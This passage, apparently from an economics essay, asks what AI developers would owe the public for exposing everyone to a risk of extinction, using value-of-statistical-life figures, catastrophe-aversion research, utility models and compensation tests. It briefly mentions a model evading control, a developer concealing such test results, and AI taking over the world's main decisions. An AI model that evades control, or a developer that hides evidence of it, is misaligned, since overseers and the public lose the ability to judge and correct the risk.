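Kniesner and colleagues warn that the correction in the last two rows would reduce a VSL of $7 million to about $1 million and change which safety rules pass a cost-benefit test. They reject the correction because they found no gap between WTA and WTP in wages. Their evidence supports the first row, at least for risks as small as those at work. For the woman with $500,000, limited wealth would add about $12,000 to the WTA in that row.

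At Pega and colleagues' world average VSL of $3.76 million, compensation for a 1 percent risk of death would be $37,600 a person. For 8 billion people, that comes to about $300 trillion, or three years of world output. A WTA/WTP ratio of 10.06 would make it thirty years. Calabresi and Melamed discuss a similar problem, in which a landowner's sale to a polluter would hurt many neighbors. They argue that if the total compensation would be more than any buyer would pay, the state should forbid the sale rather than waste effort working out the price. By that reasoning, a regulator who believed the risk was 1 percent could skip the choice between WTP and WTA, since no developer could pay either in cash.

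### The case for using willingness to pay anyway

Agencies mostly value safety by what people would pay for it, and departing from that can produce strange results. Suppose a regulator values a life at HHS's $14.1 million for road safety but at ten times that, $141 million, for risks from AI. She would reject an AI project worth $140 million because it is expected to kill one person. She would also reject a $141 million road program that would save nine people, because nine lives at the ordinary value come to only $127 million. Approving both would have had a net cost of about $1 million, and one person would have died instead of nine.

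A defender of WTA can answer that declining to build a road barrier does not infringe anyone's right, whereas exposing people to a new danger does. That answer gives a better reason to use WTA for setting payments than for deciding what to permit. A regulator choosing how to save the most lives with a limited budget has good reason to use one value throughout, but the price of a barrier elsewhere has little bearing on what a developer owes the people it exposes.

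The other argument for WTP is caution about the evidence. *Reference-Dependence Effects in Benefit Assessment* (Viscusi 2015) notes that people may react to changes in cost as well as changes in risk, which gives four possible measures instead of two. In experiments on water quality, the reaction to cost was especially strong. Viscusi argues that using any measure other than WTP requires evidence from the same setting, and that analysts should ask whether the reaction behind the higher figure is rational. No such evidence exists for AI, since the ratios come from mugs, sandwiches and hunting licenses. But the wage figures come from miners and truck drivers, so the same standard also counts against applying their WTP to AI.

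Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, doubts that choosing the right measure can settle such disputes. Suppose that exposing the woman to a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 to a developer. She would want $112,000 to agree, so the developer couldn't buy her consent and still profit. But she would pay at most $90,600 to stop the project, so she couldn't buy the developer off either. The Kaldor-Hicks test therefore gives opposite results depending on who has to pay whom. If a policy benefits and harms the same people, Hammitt says, their preference for it cannot depend on how an economist words the question. If it benefits some people and harms others, he would ask directly whether the benefits justify the harm.

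That advice suits a decision on whether to allow a project, but calculating a debt requires a specific amount. If people have a right not to be exposed, they are owed what they would accept to bear the risk. The wage-based VSL is the best available estimate of that amount for risks of a few in 100,000 a year. Standard theory alone implies that it is too low for risks of several percent, so a regulator who distrusts the survey ratios could still charge the higher sums in the first table.

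## When everyone would die at once

The VSL puts a price on one person's risk of death, regardless of who else would die. At $10 million a life, a 1 percent risk costs $100,000 whether it comes from a disease that kills people at random or from an AI system that might kill everyone. This is right for someone who cares only about herself, because her own chance of dying is the same in both cases. But most people also care about others and about what happens after they die.

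### Eighty million expected deaths in both cases

Suppose a disease gives each of the world's 8 billion people an independent 1 percent chance of death. Suppose instead that an AI system has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion. A risk is correlated when it affects many people in the same event, and the AI risk is perfectly correlated because either everyone dies or no one does.

| | Disease | AI system |
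|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 80 million |
| Standard deviation | about 8,900 | about 796 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | practically zero | 99% |
| Chance that everybody dies | practically zero | 1% |

The standard deviation measures how far the death toll typically differs from its average. For *N* people who each face a risk *p*, it is √(N·p·(1 − p)) if their deaths are independent and N·√(p·(1 − p)) if they all die together. The second is √N times the first, or about 89,000 times for 8 billion people. The disease would almost certainly kill between 79.97 and 80.03 million people, while the AI system would kill either nobody or everybody.

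Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call one risk more catastrophic than another if both have the same expected deaths but the first has more widely spread outcomes. Someone who prefers the narrower spread is catastrophe averse, and someone who prefers the wider one is catastrophe accepting. Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral, so at $10 million a life it assigns the same $800 trillion cost to the disease and the AI system.

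### What changes when she would not die alone

A woman who dies of the disease can leave her money to her children, who will probably survive her. This makes death a little less bad for her, and the formula for the VSL includes it as the value she places on wealth after her death. If everyone dies, that value is zero, so her price rises. Workers' wages reflect ordinary deaths, in which heirs survive, so a VSL based on wages is slightly too low for extinction. If leaving an estate makes death a tenth less bad for her, the $100,000 should be about $111,000.

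Grief has the opposite effect. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they split up, one will certainly die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, each has the same one-in-four chance of dying, but nobody is left to grieve. Schelling thought society should encourage them to take the same plane.

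The same reasoning applies to the woman if she has a partner, two children and two living parents. Under the disease, there is about a 4.9 percent chance that she will survive and lose at least one of them. If she counts each loss as a tenth as bad as her own death, grief adds about $50,000 to her price. Under the AI risk, grief adds nothing. With these invented weights, she would charge about $150,000 to accept the risk of the disease and $111,000 to accept the risk of extinction. Her concern for her children's lives doesn't affect the comparison, because each child has a 1 percent chance of dying either way.

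Her projects raise the price again. If she has spent thirty years on a dictionary, the disease might kill her but would probably leave colleagues to finish it and readers to use it, whereas extinction would leave neither. This seems to matter to many people. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the reasons people endorsed most strongly for why extinction would be bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died.

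A catastrophe can also damage institutions. The US President and Vice President don't travel together, so that one crash cannot kill both. Rheinberger and Treich note that a large asteroid collision would probably stop the courts from working, which would be a further loss to the survivors. That loss is a reason to charge more for a catastrophe that kills half of humanity. Extinction would leave nobody who needed a court, so the loss of institutions adds to its price only for people who care now about what they would leave behind.

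### Why pooling fails

People normally deal with the risk of an early death by pooling it. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 percent risk, and their fund promises $5 million to the family of anyone who dies. The expected 100 deaths would cost each member $50,000. In a very bad year, three standard deviations above the average, about 130 would die, so a cautious fund would collect $65,000 from each member. If all 8 billion people joined and their deaths were independent, the same safety margin would add only about $17 to each person's $50,000.

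More members make the fund safer because unexpected deaths in one place offset unexpected survivals in another. The standard deviation of deaths per member is

√( p·(1 − p)·[1/N + ρ·(1 − 1/N)] )

where ρ is the correlation between any two members' deaths. If ρ is zero, this shrinks towards zero as the fund grows. If ρ is 1, it stays at about 0.0995, ten times the expected death rate, however many people join. Even a correlation of 0.01 would leave the largest possible fund with a typical error as big as its expected bill.

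With the AI risk, the fund collects $50,000 from each member and then owes either nothing or $5 million per member, which is a hundred times what it holds. A local pool can borrow from outsiders after a disaster, but a pool of all humanity has no outsiders to borrow from, and extinction would leave no families to receive the money.

The same gap appears in hazard pay, which usually has two parts. Suppose a mine pays $1,000 a year extra for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death and also promises $1 million to the family of anyone it kills. The promise costs the mine an average of $100 a year for each worker, so the whole package is worth about $1,100. A developer can't offer the survivor benefit, so it would underpay if it copied only the $1,000. It would have to add the $100 to the payment now. A recipient could then give the money to her children, who would have at least some time to spend it.

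### Equal risk and the fear of catastrophe

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney assumed that society judges a risk only by how many people die. He showed that a preference for sharing risk equally then makes society risk prone, which conflicts with wanting to avoid catastrophes.

The case of two people shows why. Say their separate risks are *p₁* and *p₂*, and their total is fixed. If u(*n*) is how good society considers an outcome with *n* deaths, the expected value is

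a constant + p₁p₂ · [u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2)]

The product p₁p₂ is largest when the risks are equal. If two people each face a 10 percent risk, there is a 1 percent chance that both die, but if one faces 20 percent and the other faces none, they cannot both die. A society that always prefers the equal split must therefore have a positive number in the brackets. This means it would rather take an equal chance of no deaths or two deaths than accept one certain death. If it had the same preference about 8 billion people, it would prefer the AI system to the disease.

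People like risks to be shared equally. In an experiment that Rheinberger and Treich describe, 53 people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could leave everyone with a 10 percent risk of death, or leave northerners with a 5 percent risk and southerners with 15 percent. The expected number of deaths was 10 either way, and all but one person chose equal risks.

Broome (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity in Risk Bearing*, rejected Keeney's conclusion that such people must be risk prone, because a utility function that depends only on the number of deaths can't account for how fairly the risk is shared. Peter Diamond's example against a related theory shows the problem. If only one of two people can have a prize, most of us would rather toss a coin than give it to Ann, even though one person wins either way. The people who gave equal doses may likewise have wanted to be fair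 to the southerners, without thinking that deaths are more tolerable when they happen together.

In *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984), Fishburn set out six principles of equity for a society of two people and worked out which of them a single measure could satisfy together. Fishburn and Philip Straffin compared whole distributions of deaths in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* (1989). Their approach can treat two risks as equivalent if each person's risk and the distribution of death tolls are the same in both. In *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity* (2008), Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli object that this ignores who dies with whom. In one of their lifeboat cases, a man has a one in four chance of drowning under either of two plans, but he would drown alone under one and with two companions under the other. They think society may reasonably care about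 the difference.

Keeney's result also assumes that people's risks are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) extends it to dependent risks because the original has limited relevance to real catastrophes. Keeney's result applies even less directly to the choice between the disease and the AI system, since everyone faces a 1 percent risk in both. The conflict would matter if a regulator could protect some people from AI by leaving others more exposed, but no regulator can make some people safer than others from extinction.

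The economist Marc Fleurbaey shares Keeney's worry about concentrating risk on a few people and doubts that avoiding catastrophes is valuable in itself. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) compares three hazards that threaten two people, each with one expected death if the hazard strikes. In the first, exactly one person dies. In the second, each person has a separate even chance of dying. In the third, there is an even chance that both die, and otherwise both live. The chance that nobody dies is zero, a quarter and a half respectively, so Fleurbaey would give the highest priority to preventing the first hazard and the lowest to preventing the third. He argues that if everyone fares equally whatever happens, the population is like one person taking a gamble, and society should respect its unanimous preference.

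That supports basing the price on what people themselves would accept. A regulator that treated avoiding catastrophes as a goal in itself might forbid an AI project even if everyone had accepted the risk at the price offered. But Fleurbaey also suggests why extinction seems worse than his argument allows. He thinks the wish to avoid catastrophes is attractive only because a disaster for one generation may prevent the next from existing, and that it loses its appeal once the calculation includes future generations. However, his model assumes a fixed set of people, and extinction would affect how many people ever exist.

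### Whether people are averse to catastrophes

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission observed that the public seemed to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rare severe ones. Surveys mostly find the opposite. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich collected, 13 pointed to catastrophe acceptance, three to aversion, and three were mixed.

One study asked 222 people about deaths on the London Underground. Twenty percent thought that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse. Such answers can change when a question is repeated. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott reported that 100 of 118 people approved of sacrificing one unidentified person to spare 99 others a 1 in 100 risk each. When other researchers repeated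 the question, 42 of 53 people preferred to share the risk.

Two of the three results that showed aversion came from unusual settings. One was a survey of 22 senior French officials, who were strongly averse, perhaps because they were personally responsible for local safety. The other was a study of nuclear accidents, which people dread. In a study of road accidents, by contrast, Rheinberger found that the badness of an accident rose with the number of deaths to the power of 0.84. If this held up to 8 billion deaths, a 1 percent chance of extinction would be only about 48 percent as bad as 80 million certain deaths. With a power of 1.2, it would be about two and a half times as bad.

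Neither figure deserves much trust, because that study asked about accidents that killed between one and six people a year. Most of the others involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and all of them asked people to decide about other people's lives in imaginary cases. In one exception, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a one in a million chance that 200 million people would die, an even chance that 400 would die, and the certain death of 200. All three have 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would tackle the biggest disaster first, because he thinks losing two-thirds of the US population is far worse than a million separate losses of 200 people. Rheinberger and Treich nonetheless classify the responses to his survey as catastrophe accepting.

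People may find it hard to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths, a tendency psychologists call psychophysical numbing. They may also excuse big disasters too easily. Some of Rheinberger's participants said they would hold a planner responsible for many small accidents but thought of rare large ones as random acts. That excuse would hardly apply to AI developers, who know about the risk and choose to take it.

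Some regulators lean the other way. Several European countries draw a line showing how often they will tolerate accidents of each size. If the line is steep enough, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be more than ten times rarer. Even a neutral line, which requires it to be exactly ten times rarer, would rule out the AI system. If a regulator tolerates an accident that kills ten people once in 1,000 years, the neutral line allows one that kills 8 billion once in 800 billion years. Rheinberger and Treich complain that such rules have little theory behind them, so the neutral line is a better guide to what these governments already do than to a fair price.

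### Whether extinction is worse than the deaths

The scenarios in the surveys above spread deaths in different ways, but some people always survived. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say the bigger difference is between peace and the first war, but he thought it was between the two wars.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this on the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. They then asked those who gave the expected order which difference was greater, and counted anyone who chose the difference between the two catastrophes as judging extinction "uniquely bad". Some participants first read that humanity could have a long future if it survived,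 while others read that the future would be long and better than today "in every conceivable way".

| Who answered | No extra information | Reminded of the long term | Told of a very good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not asked | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | not asked | 95% |

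The last row comes from samples of only 28 and 37 people. Schubert and colleagues also tried to make people focus less on immediate suffering. In the British group, 44 percent judged extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, and 47 percent did when the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the American group these figures were 35 and 29 percent, and the 29 percent was not significantly different from the 19 percent who gave that answer in the original scenario.

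The low numbers in the first column don't show that most people are indifferent to the future. In a world of 8 billion people, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent causes 6.4 billion deaths, and going from there to extinction adds only 1.6 billion. If every death counts equally, a person will judge the last step greater only if she thinks losing the future is worse than another 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who thought it was as bad as 4 billion deaths would still judge the first step greater, as the majority did.

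This threshold gives a rough idea of how much concern for humanity's future could justify adding to the price. If losing that future were as bad as 4.8 billion deaths, extinction would be 60 percent worse than the 8 billion deaths alone, and the $100,000 price would become $160,000. Most people who received no prompt put the loss lower than that, and most of those who heard about a very good future put it higher. But they were judging how bad an outcome would be for the world, not how much money they would accept for themselves.

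Coleman and colleagues found that between 66 and 70 percent of people in their American and Chinese samples thought extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Between 21 and 27 percent thought it would be neither good nor bad, and a few thought it would be good. Americans also ranked preventing extinction below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Paying everyone the same surcharge would therefore compensate some people for a loss they say they wouldn't mind. They would still be owed payment for the risk to themselves.

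The surcharge could also be much larger. In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner valued preventing extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of 12 billion people. He set the value of a life that high to reflect the horror of extinction. At that rate, a 1 percent risk would cost $280,000 a person. Even this figure counts only people alive in 2100.

### What developers could owe to people not yet born

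Some future people have a straightforward claim. If an AI system built in 2027 could kill everyone in 2060, a child born in 2050 will spend ten years at risk from it. Her claim is no weaker because the company built the system before she was born, just as a time bomb's victim would still have a claim if someone had planted the bomb before her birth.

A single payment to everyone now alive would miss a child born in 2060. A yearly payment to everyone alive that year would include each new child automatically. At the $490 a year that the superforecasters' estimate implies, the child born in 2060 would receive about $20,000 by 2100. The company might no longer exist by then, so a regulator would have to collect the money early and keep it in a trust.

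A developer could raise the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. AI will change whom people meet, where they live and when they have children, so many people born in 2050 would not have existed without it and could hardly claim that it left them worse off. The right not to be put at risk, which McCarthy defends, offers a reply. Once a child is alive, she can have that right whatever led to her birth, and the fair comparison is between her life with the danger and the same life without it.

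The people who would live after the danger has passed are much harder to pay. If humanity survives, people born in 2200 will never have faced the risk, and if it doesn't, they will never exist, so nobody will have missed out on a life. McCarthy's point that a risk worsens people's prospects doesn't help, because someone who doesn't exist has no prospects to worsen.

Even so, their absence may be the worst part of extinction. Schubert and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that the future could contain at least 10¹⁶ human lives. A 1 percent chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 10¹⁴ lives, more than a million times the 80 million expected deaths among people alive now. At $10 million per life, the charge would be about ten million times the world's yearly output, and Soares's premium is unpayable for the same reason.

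That calculation assumes that adding happy people makes the world better. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans about this on a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was 4.45, barely above the midpoint. Someone who firmly agrees has a very strong reason to stop the project, but that reason is not a debt, because a debt must be owed to someone. A developer could pay into a trust for the people of 2200, but they would receive the money only if extinction never happened.

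The living can still be paid for their own concern about those people. A grandmother who hopes her family will go on for centuries could include the loss of that hope in the price she asks for bearing the risk. But she might say that nothing she could buy with the money would make up for the end of her family.

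## Is there any sum that would be enough?

The grandmother may be right that no money could make up for the end of her family. Someone who cares only about her own life might also refuse every offer if extra money does her too little good, and economists can work out when that happens.

### The condition for an adequate payment

Let u(*c*) be how good a year of life is for a woman who consumes *c* in that year, and count death as zero. She faces a single immediate chance *d* of dying. In return she receives enough money to consume *c*′ instead of *c* for the rest of her life. The payment is adequate if

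(1 − d) × u(c′) = u(c)

The left side is the value of her richer life multiplied by her chance of surviving to enjoy it, and the right side is the value of her present life without the danger. To solve for *c*′, we need to know how much a year of life is worth to her and how quickly extra money loses its value to her as she gets richer.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) values a year of life at about $250,000, based on a value of statistical life of $10 million and a forty-year-old with forty years left. That is about 4.5 times the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year, a figure from his later work on safety spending. Relative risk aversion measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as a person consumes more. At 1, which is logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption does the person the same amount of good. At 2, each doubling does half as much good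 as the one before, so all the doublings together add only a limited amount.

With average consumption as the unit, risk aversion of 2 gives u(*c*) = 5.5 − 1/*c*. Her present life scores 4.5, and no amount of money can lift it above 5.5. Under logarithmic utility, u(*c*) = 4.5 + ln *c*, which has no upper limit. The payments come out as follows:

| Risk of death | Consumption needed, risk aversion 2 | Consumption needed, logarithmic |
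|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 1.017 times today's | 1.017 times today's |
| 1% | 1.05 times | 1.05 times |
| 5% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 15% | 4.9 times | 2.2 times |
| 18% | 82 times | 2.7 times |
| 33% | no sum is enough | 9.2 times |
| 50% | no sum is enough | 90 times |

At a 0.38 percent risk she needs about $980 a year, or $39,000 over forty years, close to the price from the VSL. For small risks the shape of the curve hardly matters. At 10 percent she needs her consumption doubled for life, and above 1 − 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 18.2 percent, even infinite wealth would not be enough. The mean answer in the latest survey of AI researchers, 18.3 percent, is just above that limit, although the survey question also covered a permanent loss of human power.

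The limit falls to 10 percent if her risk aversion is 3, and to about 14 percent if her life is valued at $14.1 million, the figure HHS uses. The woman with $500,000 would accept $4.1 million for a 10 percent risk under logarithmic utility, but if her risk aversion were 2, no sum would be enough for a risk above 4.8 percent.

Logarithmic utility always yields a finite sum, but the sum can be too large to mean anything. For a 90 percent risk, the woman in the table would need about 390 quadrillion times her present consumption. Most estimates of risk aversion are above 1, which favors the version with a limit. But these estimates come from ordinary decisions about work and saving, and nobody has observed people choosing between their present income and one 82 times larger.

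Payment in advance helps her if the danger arrives late. If it strikes after ten of her forty years, she enjoys ten richer years for certain and risks only the other thirty. If she has no preference for having things sooner, the extra consumption she requires to accept a 10 percent risk falls from 100 percent to 57 percent, and the largest risk she would accept for any sum rises to about 24 percent.

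A rich company can double one person's consumption by giving them money that other people would have spent. It cannot double everyone's consumption that way, because the world would have to produce twice as much for people to consume. Adequate payment to everyone for a large risk would have to come from economic growth.

### Paying with growth and longer lives

Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for the growth AI might bring. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and brings a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. He takes consumption to be about $40,000 in this model, so he values a year of life at six times consumption. Running the AI for another year therefore brings a gain of 10 percent of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 6 percent, which is 1 percent of six years' consumption.

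In Jones's model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of human extinction. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to their consumption, and they should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. Under logarithmic utility, that takes forty years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and humanity runs a one in three chance of dying out. With risk aversion of 2, people stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, having run a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should never start, because the risk from a year of AI is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption, and the gain is only 10 percent. Jones says he made up both yearly risks to show how much the results depend on them.

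His fuller model has a single danger at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

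With risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1 percent. That is half the limit of one in seven, or 14 percent, that the earlier reasoning gives when a year of life is worth six years' consumption. The limit is halved in Jones's model because people would have become richer without AI, and the gamble puts that growth at risk too. The same correction would cut the 18.2 percent to about 9 percent.

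Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. Jones explains that longer life is "in the same units" as the risk. A second car does a person less good than her first, but an extra decade of life doesn't lose its value in the same way. Someone who cared equally about every year of her life would accept a 50 percent chance of death to live twice as long.

The result depends on life expectancy doubling, which follows from Jones's assumption that people of every age have the same chance of dying. Real death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, so halving them at all ages would add only about eight years to a life. A woman with forty years left would accept at most a one in six risk for that alone, and less if she cares less about years so far away. She would also have only a promise of longer life when she took the risk, because the cures would come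 after the danger. Medicine she could take before anyone built the dangerous system would count as ex ante compensation in kind.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach much stricter limits in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume that AI takes over the world's main decisions and raises growth to 30 percent a year, that people discount the future at 3 percent, and that risk aversion is 1.5. Under these assumptions, a planner acting for humanity would accept a risk of immediate extinction only if it were below 0.28 percent. The planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years later. Under logarithmic utility, the limit on the risk of immediate extinction rises to 45 percent.

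The 0.28 percent comes mostly from how Growiec and Prettner value life. They measure consumption as a multiple of the bare minimum for survival, and their results fit a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum. With risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption. A forty-year-old's remaining life would be worth nearly $1 billion, about seventy times HHS's central figure. If a year of life is worth 4.5 years' consumption instead, the acceptable risk in the same model rises to nearly 20 percent. Their warning against building such systems would still apply to anyone who thinks the risk is higher than that.

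They also doubt that longer life changes much. They argue that AI might lower the risk of extinction from other causes, but that this risk is tiny compared with the one AI adds, and that AI might raise it by helping people design pathogens. The point about pathogens is fair, but the comparison of extinction risks misses Jones's argument, which is about cancer and heart disease. People are far more likely to die of those than in an asteroid strike.

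### What people don't know when they accept

All these sums are calculated for someone who *might* die. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, objects that such prices exist only because nobody knows who the victims will be.

Broome starts from a strict form of the compensation test, in which the winners actually pay the losers. Each loser names the smallest sum that would fully compensate her, and the project is good if everyone can be paid that sum with something left over. A person whom the project will certainly kill at once would accept no finite sum, because money is no use to her when she is dead (Broome leaves out bequests). One certain death would then outweigh any benefit to any number of people, which can't be right. The economist E. J. Mishan avoided this result by pricing the risk of death instead of the death itself. Projects rarely kill people who can be identified in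 advance, and people do accept finite sums for a small risk.

Broome thinks it is a trick to rely on not knowing who will die. Suppose officials have a sealed list of the people a project will kill. They can compensate everyone cheaply if they leave it sealed, but the project becomes infinitely costly if they open it. If the names will instead come out tomorrow, a government can go ahead by deciding today. Mishan's method also ranks a project that will kill a thousand unknown people above one that will kill a single known person. Broome thinks a project should be valued as people would value it once they know who will die, when some would refuse any sum.

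Broome's argument doesn't apply to every way of pricing lives. Hammitt and Treich (2007) find that cost-benefit analysis does not systematically favor known victims over unknown ones. When it is based on what people would pay for safety, it can even favor the unknown ones. The woman with $500,000 could pay no more than that to escape certain death, while ten thousand women like her, each facing a 1 in 10,000 risk, would together pay about $10 million. But Broome objects to the sums people would accept as compensation, which are what a developer would owe.

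If the risk is extinction, the list in the box has either everyone's name on it or no names at all. With a 1 percent risk, there is a 99 percent chance that the list is blank. Broome's government behaves unfairly because it knows that somebody will die, and that this person would refuse any sum if she knew she was the one. Nobody knows that AI will kill anyone. The developer also wouldn't be sacrificing a few people for the rest, since everyone would live or die together. The charge of trickery is therefore weaker here than it would be for a plant that was certain to kill one of its neighbors.

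Part of the argument still holds. In another of Broome's cases, the government knows the names but hasn't told the people, and he finds the unfairness especially clear there. A developer that kept quiet about tests showing its model evading control would be taking a similar advantage, and one that skipped the tests would be choosing not to find out. At the least, a developer would have to publish what it knows before anyone could call the price fair.

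If the list turned out to hold everyone's name, the payment would not have compensated any of the 8 billion people on it. Broome doesn't treat that loss as infinitely bad, which would make even a one in a trillion chance of it intolerable. A project that fails the compensation test will leave somebody worse off, he says, but it may still be right. He imagines running the test with roses instead of money. No number of roses would compensate people for a major loss, but nobody would infer that the loss was infinitely bad. Money can make up for more losses than roses can, but not for the loss of a life.

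The same caution applies to the 18 percent limit. At that point more money can do her no further good, but an 18 percent risk is not infinitely worse than a 17 percent risk. According to *How to value a person's life*, the value of a risk is proportional to its probability, so the compensating sum is a poor measure because it is not proportional. In the first table, the compensating sum for a 10 percent risk is about twenty times the sum for a 1 percent risk.

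### People who refuse any sum

A payment that is enough for the average person will be too small for others. With risk aversion of 2, the limit is 9 percent for someone who consumes twice the American average and 1.8 percent for someone who consumes ten times the average. Jones likewise expects poor people to accept gambles that rich people would refuse. But the formula gives no value to the life of anyone who consumes less than about $10,000 a year, which is absurd, so anyone applying it worldwide would have to refit it for poorer countries.

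Other people would refuse for reasons unrelated to wealth. Some think it wrong to gamble with their children's lives at any price. When a man turns down a job in a mine, the mine hires somebody else and he stays safe. A man who turns down a payment for AI risk faces the same danger as the people who accept it, unless his refusal stops the project for everybody.

Giving each person a veto would make any project impossible, and a patient with a disease that AI might cure could die because a stranger said no. It would also reward bluffing. A person who claims to refuse every sum may, like Calabresi and Melamed's landowner, just want a bigger one, and nobody can tell.

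Majorities already bind minorities on dangerous matters, such as speed limits and nuclear plants. This is tolerable because people who lose one vote may win the next and can campaign to reverse a bad decision, but neither is possible if everyone is dead. If people have a right not to be put at risk, as McCarthy argues, a majority also can't waive that right for someone who objects, though he thinks people may impose small risks on a crowd without asking.

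The size of the risk seems to determine how much weight a refusal deserves. Someone who refuses every sum for a one in a million risk probably takes larger risks to visit her friends, so other people can fairly pay her the standard price and go ahead. At a 10 percent risk, a person who consumes twice the average is right to say that no sum would be enough, if the formula with a limit describes her. A majority that claimed to have compensated her would then be wrong. Between these two cases, the majority's claim weakens gradually, with no obvious point at which it fails.

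In any case, no majority has accepted any sum. Americans make up about 4 percent of humanity, so even a majority vote in the United States would represent only about 2 percent of the people exposed. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the decision. They think these people's careers suggest unusually little aversion to existential risk, and that rivals may make them feel they have no choice. According to a Reuters report cited in the Common Dreams opinion piece, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft prospectus. Investors alarmed by this can choose not to buy the shares, but they would still be exposed to the risk, as would everyone else.

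### Forbidding what money can't cover

If no sum is enough, a developer can't get permission by paying, and the question is whether to allow the activity at all. The Common Dreams piece proposes that Congress require a federal license before any frontier developer sells shares to the public. Regulators could order a pause, and long-term contracts for computing power could not override it. Developers would also need insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms". These would cover disasters that leave survivors, while licensing would address those that leave none. The piece's main precedent is nuclear power, which Congress opened to private companies in 1954 only under federal license.

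The usual reply is that people price small risks of death every day. If being unable to compensate the dead justified a ban, governments would have to ground every airplane. The textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory* discusses whether a government should prohibit a sport that kills one player in six, such as Russian roulette, or one with a one in a million chance of death per day, such as downhill skiing. Under the condition for adequate payment, with risk aversion of 2, a day's skiing requires about 25 cents more a year for life, and one round of roulette requires ten times a person's present consumption.

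The reply succeeds against a ban on all risk, but it helps a developer only if the risk it creates is small. The published estimates for AI range from 0.38 to 33 percent, so some are below the limit and others are above it. Skiers also choose to ski, whereas people put at risk by AI may not have chosen that risk.

Licensing also requires a number, because the regulator has to decide how much risk to allow. Suppose she allows any system with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. If a life is valued at $10 million, each person still bears a risk valued at up to $1,000. Unless the license also requires payment, she has in effect priced that risk at zero. A regulator can therefore require both a license and a payment for the same system.

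Her harder problem is that she won't know the risk. If she thinks it equally likely to be 1 percent or 20 percent, her overall estimate of each person's chance of death is 10.5 percent. Adequate payment for that risk would slightly more than double everyone's consumption for life. Charging for only 1 percent because the higher figure is unproven would leave people badly underpaid. No developer could pay the full amount in advance, so she would have to withhold the license until better evidence lowered her estimate.

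## Compensation that could be paid and compensation that is paid

A developer that can't pay everyone may reply that it doesn't need to, because the Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. Governments often approve projects on that basis. The test is based on papers that Kaldor and Hicks published in 1939.

### From the Corn Laws to a general test

In 1846 Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain. Consumers got cheaper bread and landowners lost income. The Pareto test, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, approves a change only if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The repeal failed that test, as nearly every reform does. According to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, the economist Roy Harrod complained in 1938 that economists who refused to weigh one person's gain against another's loss could give no advice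 at all.

Kaldor thought economists could give advice without weighing one group's gains against another's losses. In his view, repealing the Corn Laws was an improvement if consumers could compensate the landowners in full and still be better off. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* quotes him as adding that whether the landowners should actually get the money is a political question, on which economists have no special authority.

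Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, turned this into a general theory. He wrote that comparing the satisfactions of different people is like taking a temperature with thermometers that work on different principles. He avoided the comparison by approving any change that would "allow of compensation" and still show a net advantage. He admitted that reformers had usually left out the compensation, and that progress had "accumulated a roll of victims".

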